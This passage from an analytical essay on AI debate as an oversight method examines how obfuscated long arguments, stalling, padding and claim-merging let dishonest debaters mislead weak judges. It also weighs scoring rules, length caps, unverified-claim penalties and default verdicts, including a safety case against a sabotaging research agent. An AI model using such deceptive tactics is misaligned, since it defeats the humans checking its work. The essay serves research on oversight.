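The honest objector gains an average of 0.024*g* per debate, which is small compared with the luck in any single debate, so it would take about 700 debates to distinguish the gain from chance. With a million-step argument, it would take more than 300 million debates.

### Scoring that isn't zero-sum

Rewarding the objector this way also means that the debate is no longer zero-sum. Demski proposed making debate non-zero-sum for a similar reason. In a zero-sum debate, a dishonest player has an incentive to attack all of the honest player's arguments, even if this gives it only a slim chance of winning.

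In Demski's version, the judge scores each statement when it is made, assuming that nobody will refute it. A player gets 1 point for a reply that seems to defeat the previous statement, and whoever made that statement loses 2. Conceding scores 0. Suppose one AI system advises someone to spend $100 on a kitten. A second objects that the person's next apartment may not allow pets, and suggests buying donuts for colleagues instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts, and the second concedes. Each system has won 1 point and lost 2.

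The penalty for a refuted reply is 2 points because a penalty of 1 would leave lying worthwhile. With a penalty of 1, a player that makes a convincing but false reply gains 1 point immediately and loses it only if the opponent gets to refute the reply, so lying gains points on average if there is some chance that the debate ends first. With a penalty of 2, lying gains points on average only if the opponent will fail to refute the reply more than half the time.

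Conceding carries no penalty here, as the stake calculation requires. But the penalty for defeat is far too high for complexity objections. If a failed spot check counted as a defeat, the objector would be staking 2 points to win 1, nearly nineteen times the largest stake worth risking for an honest objector in the 1,000-step example. Both objectors would keep quiet, and the obfuscated argument would stand.

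Vojtěch Kovařík had already raised a more general version of this worry, which Demski quotes. In his example, a debater spots a fatal, hard-to-explain flaw. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. If both sides lose when the judge is confused, the debater will say nothing. Kovařík concluded that any departure from fully opposed incentives may give debaters a reason not to point out each other's flaws. Demski thought that fears of collusion treated the training process too much like a person, since a system trained only on its immediate reward would take the available point.

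Demski's doubts came from a long exchange with Rohin Shah in the comments. Shah pointed out that a first player could lie successfully, because the second might concede for fear that the first would answer an honest refutation with a convincing false reply. And if every argument, honest or not, has some reply that convinces the judge, then no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable way to play, since nothing in the game distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones. Demski agreed and added a note to the post saying that it gave little reason to prefer non-zero-sum scoring. The remaining hope was that lies might be harder to find during training, but in that case there should be some other way to stop a dishonest player from arguing forever. Demski concluded that the situation "would have to be pretty weird" for the scoring to be useful.

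### An objection that the judge can verify

The repairs so far leave the judge with a complaint that can't be checked directly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) instead lets a debater object that an argument is too *sensitive*, meaning that a few wrong subclaims would be enough to overturn its conclusion. Sensitivity depends only on the argument's structure, so a computer can work it out without anyone knowing which subclaims are true.

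Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it support it, and the proposer says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, the proposer must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. An objector who picks one of the supposed supporters at random then has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a misreported paper. But if the proposer says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misreported paper changes the result, and the objector may have to check all 50.

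The measure behind this is called fractional block sensitivity. Each subclaim gets a weight, such that any set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, *ρ*, is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. It is about 4 in the first example and 50 in the second. If the objector picks a subclaim at random with probability proportional to its weight, it has at least a 1 in *ρ* chance of picking a false one.

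The rules set a limit on *ρ*, and a proposer whose argument exceeds it loses at once. Otherwise the objector picks a subclaim at random by weight, so it never needs to know where the flaw is. The proposer breaks that subclaim down, and the process repeats for *d* levels until the judge decides a single small claim. A false answer loses at least once in *ρ*^*d* runs on average, and an honest proposer with a suitable argument always wins.

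A dishonest debater can't use this complaint to defeat a correct argument that is robust, which makes it an improvement on "too complex to check". Conjunctive arguments are much more vulnerable. An error in any one step of the 1,000-step argument can overturn its conclusion, so every step needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 1,000, the highest possible for an argument of that size. If the limit is lower, the argument loses whether or not it has a flaw.

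The proposer could meet a limit of 10 by arranging the steps in three levels, with ten parts that each have ten subparts of ten steps. But only one run in 1,000 (10^3) would find a single flaw, so catching it with 95% probability would take about 3,000 runs. The guarantee also treats the judge's answers as correct by definition. Over those 3,000 runs, a judge who wrongly faulted one sound step in 1,000 would raise about three alarms against a correct argument, all of them false, and about six against a flawed one, half of them false.

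Li and colleagues defend the limit by arguing that we should be suspicious of an argument that depends on many fuzzy judgements all being right. That seems reasonable for a review of the social science literature, but less so for the physics puzzles, where the honest arguments also depended on a fair number of claims all being right. An honest proposer can still win if it finds a more robust argument for the same answer, but there may not be one.

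They also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only information about the steps comes from asking the judge. With *m* questions, the chance of accepting a correct argument can exceed the chance of accepting some flawed version of it by at most *m*/*ρ*^*d*. For 50 checks of the 1,000-step argument, that is 5 percentage points, the same gap as before. The limit holds even if the checker can see the whole argument, choose each question based on the earlier answers and talk freely with the proposer. It does not account for anything the objector knows about the answer from solving the problem itself, and Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use that knowledge.

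## What do length caps and penalties for unverified claims do to correct long arguments?

A complexity objection works only if a debater raises it. Length caps and penalties for unverified claims apply automatically to every argument, so a dishonest debater can often benefit from them without doing anything. Both rules can count against a correct argument because it is long or hard to check.

### When the truth needs more rounds than the rules allow

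*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) gives a simple model of what a length cap does. The world is a long list of features, and the answer to the question depends on K of them. Two debaters who know every feature each give an answer, then take turns revealing one feature at a time for N rounds. The judge knows in advance how likely each value is and updates on the revealed features, without considering why the debaters chose them. A debater scores well if its answer is close to the judge's final belief and its opponent's answer is far from it. The judge can also look up one feature, which is enough to deter lying, so the model leaves lies out.

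The honest debater wins if K is no larger than N, because they can reveal every relevant feature without help. If K exceeds N by even one, the debate can end with an answer that is as wrong as possible.

Suppose each feature is a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1. The question is whether the first four features are all 1, and they are. The honest debater says yes and has to reveal all four to prove it. The dishonest debater says no and uses its turns to reveal irrelevant features. The judge initially gives "yes" a probability of 1/16, which doubles each time a relevant feature is revealed.

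| Rounds allowed | Judge's final belief in "yes" | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | Dishonest debater |
| 2 | 25% | Dishonest debater |
| 3 | 50% | Neither |
| 4 | 100% | Honest debater |

Now suppose one of the four features is 0. The honest debater says "no", reveals that feature in the first round and wins. A cap of one or two rounds therefore makes the judge reject a correct "yes" without preventing any false acceptances.

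The cap has no benefit here because both debaters know every feature, so neither can build an obfuscated argument. In the 1,000-step example, where neither debater can find the flaw, a 50-step cap does prevent false acceptances because the judge can check every step of any allowed argument. But it also excludes every correct argument that needs 1,000 steps, just as a judge who always rejects would.

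For some questions, revealing only part of the evidence doesn't help the judge at all. If the question is whether an odd number of the K coins came up 1, a debater that can reveal all but one of them leaves the judge at 50%, the same as if it had revealed none.

Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the scores change much when the debaters speak in the opposite order, as a sign that a debate isn't tracking the truth. This check would not reveal that a length cap is too tight for a conjunctive argument. With two rounds, the judge in the four-coin debate ends at 25% whoever speaks first.

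Length caps do less damage when the evidence they cut off could change the answer only slightly. In another version of the model, debaters reveal one binary digit of a feature per turn, and each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before. After 25 rounds, the error is at most 1/32 of the largest possible difference between answers, even though most of the world is still unrevealed. Caps also do less damage when people weigh independent pros and cons, as in choosing a car. Each debater starts with its strongest point, and the judge can stop once the losing side could not catch up even if all its remaining points were as strong as its last one. But in a conjunctive argument, where every step must hold, an error in the last step can overturn the conclusion as easily as an error in the first.

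### Stalling until time runs out

A cap also rewards a debater for wasting its opponent's time. Kovařík and Carey construct questions in which a debater can reveal a true but misleading feature that drops the judge's belief in the correct answer to zero. The other debater can restore that belief only by revealing *k* further features. For example, an objector might truthfully say that an inspector found a crack in a bridge. The proposer may then need several turns to explain that the crack is in a decorative panel that carries no load.

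Suppose the correct answer takes two rounds to prove and the cap is three. The honest debater would normally win. But if the dishonest debater makes one misleading claim that takes two rounds to rebut, the honest debater needs four rounds and reaches the cap before finishing.

Raising the length cap helps only if the dishonest debater runs out of misleading claims. Until then, each extra round lets it make another, which the honest debater needs two rounds to undo. With three such claims, the honest debater needs eight rounds to prove something that would otherwise take two.

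### What debate loses if the whole argument must be written out

In this model, the honest debater has to present everything that matters. Recursive debate was meant to avoid this requirement by following only one branch of the argument. A cap on each speech, or even on the whole transcript, therefore need not limit the length of the full argument.

Such a cap doesn't stop obfuscation either. The coin-flip argument from the first section has about a million leaves after only twenty short splits. To give an objector who guesses at least a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the debate would have to end after four splits. Honest arguments that split the same way could then have at most sixteen leaves.

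The strictest option is to make the debaters write out the whole argument. Barnes and Christiano describe the limits of such debates using two complexity classes, which are groups of problems that computer scientists sort by the resources needed to solve or check them:

- PSPACE is the class in Irving and colleagues' theorem, where a computer has a modest amount of memory but unlimited time. "Modest" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.
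- MA, short for Merlin–Arthur, contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof of modest length that a checker can verify quickly. The checker may use random numbers and has a small chance of error. If the answer is no, any supposed proof will almost certainly fail the check.

Two AIs might debate whether the first player can force a win in a board game that lasts 40 moves, with ten options at each move. A written-out winning strategy has to cover every reply by the opponent, which comes to 10^20 games. In a recursive debate, the two sides instead play a single game, and the judge looks at who won. The result settles the question only if both sides play perfectly.

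Barnes and Christiano concluded that the original hope for debate was too optimistic because real debaters have limited computing power. With such debaters, they argue, we can essentially trust only conclusions in MA, whether or not the rules require a written-out argument. If they are right, requiring one gives up little that debate could have delivered reliably.

Barnes expected practical debates to look much like this anyway. The former competitive debater who commented on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* says the limit surprises many people who know human debate, where each side has to present its whole case in its opening speeches. A written-out argument can still be much longer than the judge could read, and some protocols check it by sampling.

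Human debaters also show how a cap can fail to shorten an argument. In American policy debate, the main speeches last eight or nine minutes, and many speakers read at about 300 words per minute to fit more in. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols* raises the possibility that AI models with a token budget would switch to some compressed, inhuman language. The models could also merge steps or leave them out. A 1,000-step argument squeezed into 50 statements would satisfy the cap, but the judge would have to check twenty steps in each statement.

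### Whose words does the cap limit?

A cap on the proposer's length mainly causes false rejections, because a correct answer may have no short argument. A cap on the objector's length mainly causes false acceptances, because some mistakes take a long time to explain. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this risk for the word limit they set on their critic in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. An equal cap on both sides can increase both errors, because it hurts whichever side needs more words. That may be a proposer with a long correct argument in one debate and an objector with a subtle refutation in the next.

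Kenton and colleagues also tried something close to a cap on the proposer. They trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging the solutions and no critic. In one version, the model had to write its solution as numbered steps, each with a character limit, so that the judge could evaluate small, easy pieces one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than without the format and later fell faster. The researchers suspect the model spent effort on formatting that it would otherwise have spent on mathematics. If so, the loss came from worse solutions rather than from the judge rejecting good ones, but they don't report the two errors separately.

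Other experiments change the length of the debate by adding or removing rounds. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, judges did about as well on programming and logic problems with only the opening statements as they did with rebuttals included. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a more mixed result in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). To imitate the pressure of training, it generated 50 solutions to each problem and favoured those that did best with the judge. A rebuttal round made the favoured solutions more accurate on programming problems and visual puzzles, but less accurate on formal proofs.

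When the group gave the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest debate transcript, debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, so the extra words alone didn't explain the gains there. On the proofs, the extra thinking worked better. The main analysis used only 28 problems, so these differences between subjects are uncertain. One of the two experiments measured whether the judge labelled answers correctly, and the other measured which answers won under selection, so a rebuttal could change the second result without changing the first.

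*Debate Helps Weak Judges* reports false acceptances and false rejections separately when it compares debate with a proposer arguing alone. In the three model pairings where a critic helped, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and false rejections stayed about the same. A short critique can evidently help a judge reject wrong answers without also rejecting many more correct ones. But the critic could often point to something concrete, such as an input on which the program fails, and an obfuscated argument has no such concrete flaw to point to.

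### Putting a price on unverified claims

Unlike a length cap, an unverifiability penalty lets the proposer write as much as it likes. The simplest version is

score = V − λU,

where V is the judge's verdict, here the probability that the judge gives the answer before any penalty. U is the number of unverified claims, and λ (lambda) is the charge for each one.

Suppose a correct argument has 1,000 steps. The judge checks 50 of them, leaving 950 unverified, and gives its answer a 90% chance of being right. An obfuscated argument of the same length looks the same to the judge and also gets 90%. A third argument is also false but has only 60 steps, and its flaw is among the ten the judge doesn't check. The judge gives its answer a 60% chance.

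| λ | Correct, 1,000 steps | Obfuscated, 1,000 steps | False, 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.0002 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 0.0005 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.001 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.59 |

The short false argument beats the correct one when λ is greater than the difference in their verdicts divided by the difference in their unverified claims. Here that threshold is (0.9 − 0.6)/(950 − 10), or about 0.00032.

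To deter the obfuscated argument, λ would have to be about three times higher. If a proposer that gives no answer scores 0, the obfuscated argument stops being worthwhile only when λ exceeds 0.9/950, or about 0.00095. The correct long argument has the same threshold, so any penalty that deters the obfuscated argument also deters the correct one and makes the short false argument the highest-scoring of the three.

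The penalty is harder to defend because a checker may fail to confirm a claim that is true. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes an automatic checker that matched human labels on only 46% of a sample of citations, partly because it could not distinguish sources that don't exist from sources missing from its databases.

Stricter checking can also penalize more good claims. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether language models can tell if a legal citation supports the claim attached to it. Prompting the models to check the cited page helped them catch more bad citations, but it also raised their false positive rate, the share of good citations they flagged as bad, by 1.0 to 24.7 percentage points across two datasets. The penalty for these mistakes also grows with an argument's length. With that increase, the models would wrongly flag 10 to 247 more citations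 in an argument with 1,000 sound ones, but two or three more at most in an argument with ten.

Some fact-checking systems already have rules of this kind. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) requires each sentence of a medical answer to cite a word-for-word quotation from a clinical guideline. The AI judge may consider only that quotation as evidence and, if it can't decide between two verdicts, must choose the one that gives the claim less credit. This is reasonable for a claim about a drug dose, but a correct conclusion that follows only from three passages together could lose credit. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) is less strict. If it can't show a passage that supports its verdict, it changes the verdict to "not enough information", so a claim isn't judged false just because a passage is missing.

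Quotations also verify only that a source contains certain words, which is most useful to a judge who can't read the source. *Debate Helps Weak Judges* notes that in earlier experiments about a hidden text, debate's advantage shrank when judges could see the text. Some of the benefit had probably come from finding evidence rather than checking reasoning. In a 1,000-step argument, every quotation could be accurate and an inference between two of them could still be wrong.

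### Running up the count

The rules could penalize only the unverified steps that the objector disputes, so a long argument would lose no points if nobody questioned it. But a dishonest objector would then dispute as many sound steps as it could. If it disputes 500 and the judge has time to check only 50, the other 450 remain unverified. At λ = 0.0005, they lower the correct argument's score by 0.225, from 0.90 to 0.675. If the objector disputes all 1,000 steps, the score falls to 0.425, below that of the short false argument.

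Defending a disputed step can increase the proposer's penalty. Suppose the proposer explains the step in ten smaller ones, and the objector disputes all ten. If the judge has no time left to check them, the proposer has ten unverified claims instead of one. The penalty therefore discourages the detailed explanations that would help a judge most.

The penalty also gives the proposer a reason to merge steps. If the proposer rewrites its 1,000 steps as 20 sweeping claims, the most it can lose at the same λ is 0.01 points. A dishonest proposer can do this as easily as an honest one, and the judge is left with claims too large to check.

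Penalizing the *share* of unverified claims instead of their number would encourage padding, because the proposer could lower the share by adding true, easily checked statements that have nothing to do with the question. Something similar happens when researchers train models to be factual. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a reward based on the number of supported claims and the total number of claims. True claims that didn't address the question, called "filler claims", received about as much reward as those that did. Filler claims appeared in about two fifths of the long answers from every method that answered at length.

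A reward for relevance can discourage padding. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), training on factual precision alone made answers 24.7 percentage points more precise, but they won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's answers, partly because some of the facts were less relevant. When a reward for relevance was added, precision still rose by 23.1 points and the win rate was 54.4%. Such a reward doesn't help the honest proposer with 950 unverified steps, because all of its steps are relevant.

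### Drifting towards answers that are easy to support

A proposer can also avoid the penalty by switching to an answer it can support with a few checkable claims, even if that answer is less useful or wrong.

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models with a harsh version of the penalty. Another model split each long answer into separate claims and checked them against reference material. The answer earned the main reward only if the material supported every claim. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of passing, an answer with 5 claims would earn the reward 77% of the time, and one with 17 claims only 42% of the time.

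The answers became more accurate and much shorter. Multiplying the average number of claims per answer by the share that were correct shows what the training removed. These are the results on three tests for one of the models, Qwen3-4B, in the version that checked only its final answers:

| Test | Correct claims per answer, before → after | Incorrect claims per answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
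| Facts Grounding | 7.1 → 4.2 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| FactScore | 4.8 → 2.7 | 11.8 → 2.5 |
| LongFact | 20.3 → 10.8 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

On FactScore, where most of the original claims were wrong, this looks like a good trade. On LongFact, where nine tenths of the original claims were correct, the answers lost about five correct claims for every incorrect one removed. The answers got shorter even though the reward also included a small penalty for giving too little information.

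The trained Qwen models also refused to answer about 30% of the FactScore questions. The share of answers with no incorrect claims rose from 5% to 44%, but refusals count toward that share because they contain no claims. Refusals could therefore account for most of the improvement.

These were factual answers from a single model, without an opponent. Most of the claims could stand on their own, so a model could drop half the facts from a biography and still have a biography. The conclusion of a conjunctive argument depends on every step, so a proposer that dropped half the steps would have to hide the gap or choose a different answer.

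## Can a prior or a default verdict protect correct arguments?

A judge who has checked 50 steps out of 1,000 and found no errors still has to give a verdict. The judge could fall back on a prior, which is how likely the answer seemed before the debate, or on a default verdict set in the rules.

### What clean checks add to a prior

Bayes' theorem tells the judge how far to move from the prior. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1:

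odds after the checks = odds before × P(these results if correct) / P(these results if flawed).

In the 1,000-step example, a correct argument always passes 50 checks and a flawed one passes them 95% of the time. Passing therefore multiplies the odds that the argument is correct by 1/0.95, or about 1.053, so a judge who started at 50% ends at 51.3%. If the results were equally likely in both cases, the factor would be 1 and the judge would stay at the prior.

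| Prior | After 50 clean checks | After 500 | After 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.2% | 9.5% | 34.5% |
| 50% | 51.3% | 66.7% | 90.9% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 94.7% | 98.9% |

A prior protects a correct long argument only if the judge already thought its conclusion was likely. *Burden of Proof*, by the legal scholar Kaplow (2012), cites a British judge's remark that it takes better evidence to show that an animal in Regent's Park was a lioness than that it was an Alsatian. That is sensible, but it means a surprising correct answer also needs stronger evidence, just as a real lioness would. If the judge initially gives the answer a 5% chance of being right, 50 checks that find no error leave it at about 5%, even though a supervisor could learn a lot from a surprising answer.

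A less personal prior would be the share of long arguments on similar questions that later proved correct. Some legal scholars object to using such base rates in court because they think a verdict should depend only on the evidence in the case. Kaplow replies that if the authorities were known to prosecute innocent people often, jurors would have good reason to be more reluctant to convict. In a debate about a 1,000-step argument, a judge who ignored the base rate would have almost nothing else on which to base a verdict.

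### How confident should the judge be before accepting?

The answer depends on how harmful each mistake is. Let C_FA be the harm from a false acceptance, C_FR the harm from a false rejection, and *p* the judge's probability that the argument is correct.

- Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FA.
- Rejecting has an expected cost of *p* × C_FR.

Accepting is cheaper when

*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR).

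If wrongly accepting an argument is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the threshold for acceptance is 50%, and the judge at 51.3% accepts every argument that passes the checks. If a wrong acceptance is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10/11, or 91%, and the same judge rejects every argument, correct or not. To reach 91%, the judge would need either more than 900 clean checks or a prior above 90.5%.

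With a 50% prior, passing the 50 checks rarely changes the verdict on an argument. The judge switches from rejecting to accepting only if a false acceptance is between 1 and 1.053 times as bad as a false rejection.

A default verdict has the same effect as putting the threshold above or below 51.3%. It determines which kind of mistake occurs, but the two error rates still add up to at least 95%. Kaplow describes courts similarly, saying that, roughly, the accuracy of the legal system determines the number of mistakes and the burden of proof divides them between the two kinds.

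Courts can usually adjust this division gradually, because the strength of the evidence varies from case to case. In Kaplow's model, ties are so rare that it hardly matters who wins them. But in the 1,000-step example, the final evidence is identical for all the correct arguments and 95% of the flawed ones, so moving the threshold from 51% to 52% reverses the verdict on all of them at once.

The threshold formula also shows that high stakes alone don't justify a strict standard. Kaplow points out that multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same factor doesn't change the balance. If an AI system warns that a dam is about to fail, wrongly rejecting the warning could be far worse than evacuating a valley for nothing, so the threshold should be low. Kaplow compares this with medicine, where it would be absurd to require the same probability of illness before every treatment. A doctor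 has to weigh how much the treatment helps people who are ill against how much it harms people who aren't.

The judge also has to apply the threshold to the conclusion, not to each step, because small doubts compound. A thousand independent steps that are each 99.9% likely to be right would all pass a 91% threshold, but the chance that every one is right is only 37%. Lawyers call a similar problem the conjunction paradox. A claimant who proves two independent facts to 60% each seems to have met a 50% standard, although the chance that both are true is 36%. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argues that the paradox disappears if courts compare the probabilities of competing accounts instead of using a fixed 50%. This doesn't help a judge choosing only between "correct" and "flawed", because the more likely of two possibilities always has a probability above 50%.

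### The case for rejecting when in doubt

A default verdict against the proposer easily secures soundness, because no obfuscated argument can win if the judge rejects every argument that is too long to check. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggested that obfuscated arguments should be a problem only for completeness. Barnes replied that this had always been the idea, and that the 2020 post had never claimed that "you can't get soundness by just ignoring any arguments that are plausibly obfuscated". The difficulty was doing so without also ignoring honest arguments that look the same.

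For a judge, wrongly refusing a plan is often safer than wrongly accepting one, since people can reconsider a refused plan but may not be able to undo one they have carried out. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting where this seems right. An AI company sends a question to a research agent kept in an offline data centre. The agent works for about 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and returns something like a research paper. If the company wrongly refuses the paper, it loses that work, but if it accepts a sabotaged one, it may build later systems on false results.

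The proposed rule is therefore strict. The company debates the paper *n* times, with another version of the AI system as a checker. In UK AISI's published account of the same plan, the company uses the paper only if it wins all *n* debates.

The 1,000-step example illustrates how such a rule can reject correct papers. Suppose each debate ends with 50 random checks by a judge who wrongly faults 0.1% of sound steps, with fresh mistakes each time. A flawed paper passes one debate 90.4% of the time, so it takes 30 debates to bring its chance of passing them all below 5%. A correct paper passes one debate 95.1% of the time, but all 30 only 22% of the time. The rule would therefore reject more than three-quarters of the company's correct papers of this kind.

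Whether that is acceptable depends on how many useful papers have such arguments. Prover-estimator debate, which puts the burden on the proposer, is meant to be safe even when an argument depends on tiny differences in probability. UK AISI says the protocol returns no answer in those cases and is therefore "safe for all queries but useful only for stable queries". Buhl and colleagues add that the protocol would not be very useful if a large fraction of the relevant questions were unstable.

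### Which correct answers are lost?

The lost answers are the ones with long, fragile arguments, which people are least able to check without help. A judge could have handled many of the remaining answers with a much simpler method than debate.

One example, which Barnes attributes to Paul Christiano, is unsupervised translation, where a model learns to translate a language without seeing the same text in both languages. The model may have very good grounds for a translation, spread over a huge number of passages, but no compact argument that a person could follow. If the default verdict is rejection, the supervisors would have to do without the translation or trust it for some reason other than the debate.

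Barnes and Christiano reach a similar conclusion about important decisions in general. If debate can't verify the arguments for these decisions, people can reject the arguments but will still have to decide. They will need to find a class of arguments whose flaws debaters reliably find, or learn to trust what models have picked up from their training data.

Barnes also allows that these cases may be rare. The honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used poor tactics, and might have found sturdier arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence. UK AISI says experiments still need to test whether unstable arguments are a problem in practice and whether obfuscated ones emerge. Until someone measures this, we don't know whether rejecting arguments by default would lose a small share of the useful answers or most of them.

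The case for rejection is also weaker when single mistakes do little harm. Buhl and colleagues restrict their safety argument to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can cause only limited damage before the developers retrain the system. If a false acceptance there does half as much harm as a false rejection, the threshold for accepting falls to 33%, and a judge who is 51.3% confident that an argument is correct should accept it. The plan's strict rule for papers makes sense because the final paper matters more than any of the agent's individual steps.

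### Attaching the default to an answer, a speaker or an action

A rule that says "when in doubt, the verdict is no" attaches the default to an answer. Its weakness is that the same question can be put in two ways. UK AISI suggests asking the checker "are there untrue claims in this paper?" Suppose the debate doesn't settle this, and compare it with the opposite wording:

| Question | Default answer | Result |
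|---|---|---|
| Are there untrue claims in this paper? | No | The company uses the paper |
| Are all the claims in this paper true? | No | The company refuses the paper |

With a default verdict, asking whether at least one claim is untrue, instead of whether all the claims are true, moves the burden of proof from the proposer to the objector, even though the evidence and the argument are the same. A prior doesn't have this problem. If the judge thinks there is a 30% chance that all the claims are true, it must also think there is a 70% chance that at least one is untrue, so it will reach the same decision whichever question it is asked.

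In a recursive debate, the proposer writes the subclaims and so largely controls their wording. If unsettled subclaims count as false, the proposer can reword "every beam can carry its load" as "it is false that some beam can't carry its load" and ask for a verdict on "some beam can't carry its load". If that subclaim is unsettled, it counts as false, which supports the proposer's original claim. The rules could ban obvious negations, but many claims have no natural positive form, as with "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge is dangerous", which are both ordinary sentences.

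If the default verdict is attached to a speaker, that speaker has the same burden of proof however they word their case. In American policy debate, as *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* explains, the affirmative team has to prove its proposition and gets the last speech in return. The last speech helps somewhat against an objector who saves a criticism for the end, but it doesn't help a proposer whose argument takes 1,000 steps to check.

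A default verdict against a speaker determines who gets the reward, but it doesn't determine what anyone should believe. Suppose a proposer argues correctly, in 1,000 steps, that a bridge design is dangerous. The judge can't check the argument, so the proposer loses. Nobody has shown that the design is safe, and an engineer who took the verdict as proof of safety would in effect be applying a default in favour of building the bridge.

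For decisions, it is better to attach the default to an action, such as "don't build the bridge until someone has shown that it is safe". The wording of the question then no longer matters, as long as the rules specify in advance which result permits the action. Legal systems often work this way. Kaplow contrasts driving, which the law forbids until a person has a licence, with psychiatric confinement, where the person stays free unless the authorities make their case.

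The two examples have opposite defaults because doing nothing isn't always the cautious choice. If an AI system argues that a power plant should shut down, a rule of taking no action without proof leaves a possibly dangerous plant running. The rule writers have to decide which action is safer in each kind of case, which requires at least a rough idea of the two costs in the threshold formula.

### How proposers respond to the default

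So far, the prior has been a fixed number. In training, however, the proposer learns from the verdicts, so the rule changes which arguments reach the judge.

Kaplow (2011), in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, analyses the same problem in law. Fear of punishment deters people from doing harm, but fear of being punished by mistake also makes them give up useful activity (chilling), as when doctors avoid high-risk patients. Making liability easier to prove increases both effects. Kaplow finds that including chilling gives strikingly different results from models in which people only choose whether to do harm. Likewise, a debate designer who considered only obfuscation would reject every long argument.

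Suppose a proposer faces 100 hard questions. It has the right answer and a correct 1,000-step argument for 60 of them. On the other 40, it can answer "I don't know", which earns no reward, or give an obfuscated argument. Early in training, it has learned to build such an argument for only 10 of the 40. The judge treats a false acceptance as five times as bad as a false rejection, so it accepts an argument only if the argument is at least 83% likely to be correct.

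After 50 clean checks, the judge still has 60 correct arguments and an average of 9.5 flawed ones, so accepting by default is right 86% of the time at first. But the proposer then learns to obfuscate on all 40 questions, because obfuscation wins 95% of the time under this default and admitting ignorance never wins.

| | Correct long arguments | Obfuscated arguments | No long argument | Share correct after 50 clean checks |
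|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 60 | 10 | 30 | 86% |
| After training with a default of acceptance | 60 | 40 | 0 | 61% |
| After training with a default of rejection | 0 | 0 | 100 | None to judge |

At 61%, the judge should reject. If each false rejection counts as a loss of 1, accepting everything that passes now gives a total loss of 190, while rejecting it gives a loss of 60. But if the judge rejects by default, a correct long argument earns the proposer as little as an obfuscated one. If long arguments take any effort to write, the proposer will stop giving either kind.

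Updating the prior as training goes on doesn't solve the judge's problem. If the proposer stopped using obfuscation before it stopped using honest long arguments, most of the remaining arguments would be correct. The judge would then have reason to accept them again, which would reward obfuscation again. A designer has to choose a default for the mix of arguments that the default will produce, rather than the mix that exists when training starts.

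These responses can also make error counts misleading. In the last row of the table, the judge makes no false rejections because there are no long arguments to reject, so an experiment that counted only mistaken verdicts would miss all 60 lost answers. Relaxing the rule might even increase the number of false rejections. If the judge began to accept half of the arguments that passed its checks, and the proposer went back to offering all 60 correct ones, the judge would accept 30 more correct answers but make 30 false rejections instead of none. Kaplow describes the same effect in courts, where a stricter standard of proof can lead to more mistaken findings of liability because more innocent activity takes place and comes before a court.

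### Fining proposers for proven flaws

The proposer's response can also help the judge. Kaplow treats the size of a penalty, like the standard of proof, as a way to influence behaviour. Suppose the judge accepts any argument that passes 50 checks and gives the proposer a reward of 1, but fines the proposer *f* if a check finds a flaw. Saying "I don't know" still earns 0.

If the judge never makes mistakes, an obfuscated argument earns 0.95 − 0.05*f* on average, which is negative when the fine *f* is more than 19 times the reward. A proposer with a correct argument is never fined, so the fine deters obfuscation without discouraging correct arguments. This doesn't contradict the limit on the two error rates, because the fine reduces the number of obfuscated arguments without making the judge any better at recognising them.

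Setting the fine is harder if the judge wrongly faults 0.1% of sound steps, because honest proposers are then sometimes fined too. A fine between 9.4 and 19.5 times the reward still deters a proposer that knows its answer is false without deterring one that knows its answer is correct. Within that range, a larger fine requires the proposer to be more confident before it argues. At 17.8 times the reward, the proposer gains on average only if it is at least 91% sure that its argument has no flaw. A judge who considers false acceptances ten times as bad as false rejections would use the same threshold, but here the proposer applies it, and the proposer knows more about the answer than the judge does.

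The practical limits are the same as when an objector stakes points on a complexity objection. With a million steps, the workable range of fines nearly disappears. Even with 1,000 steps and a fine of 17.8, a debater making a correct argument gains only 0.08 points on average and occasionally loses 17.8. A system might therefore learn to avoid long arguments before it had trained on enough debates to detect the gain.

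### What follows an "unresolved" verdict?

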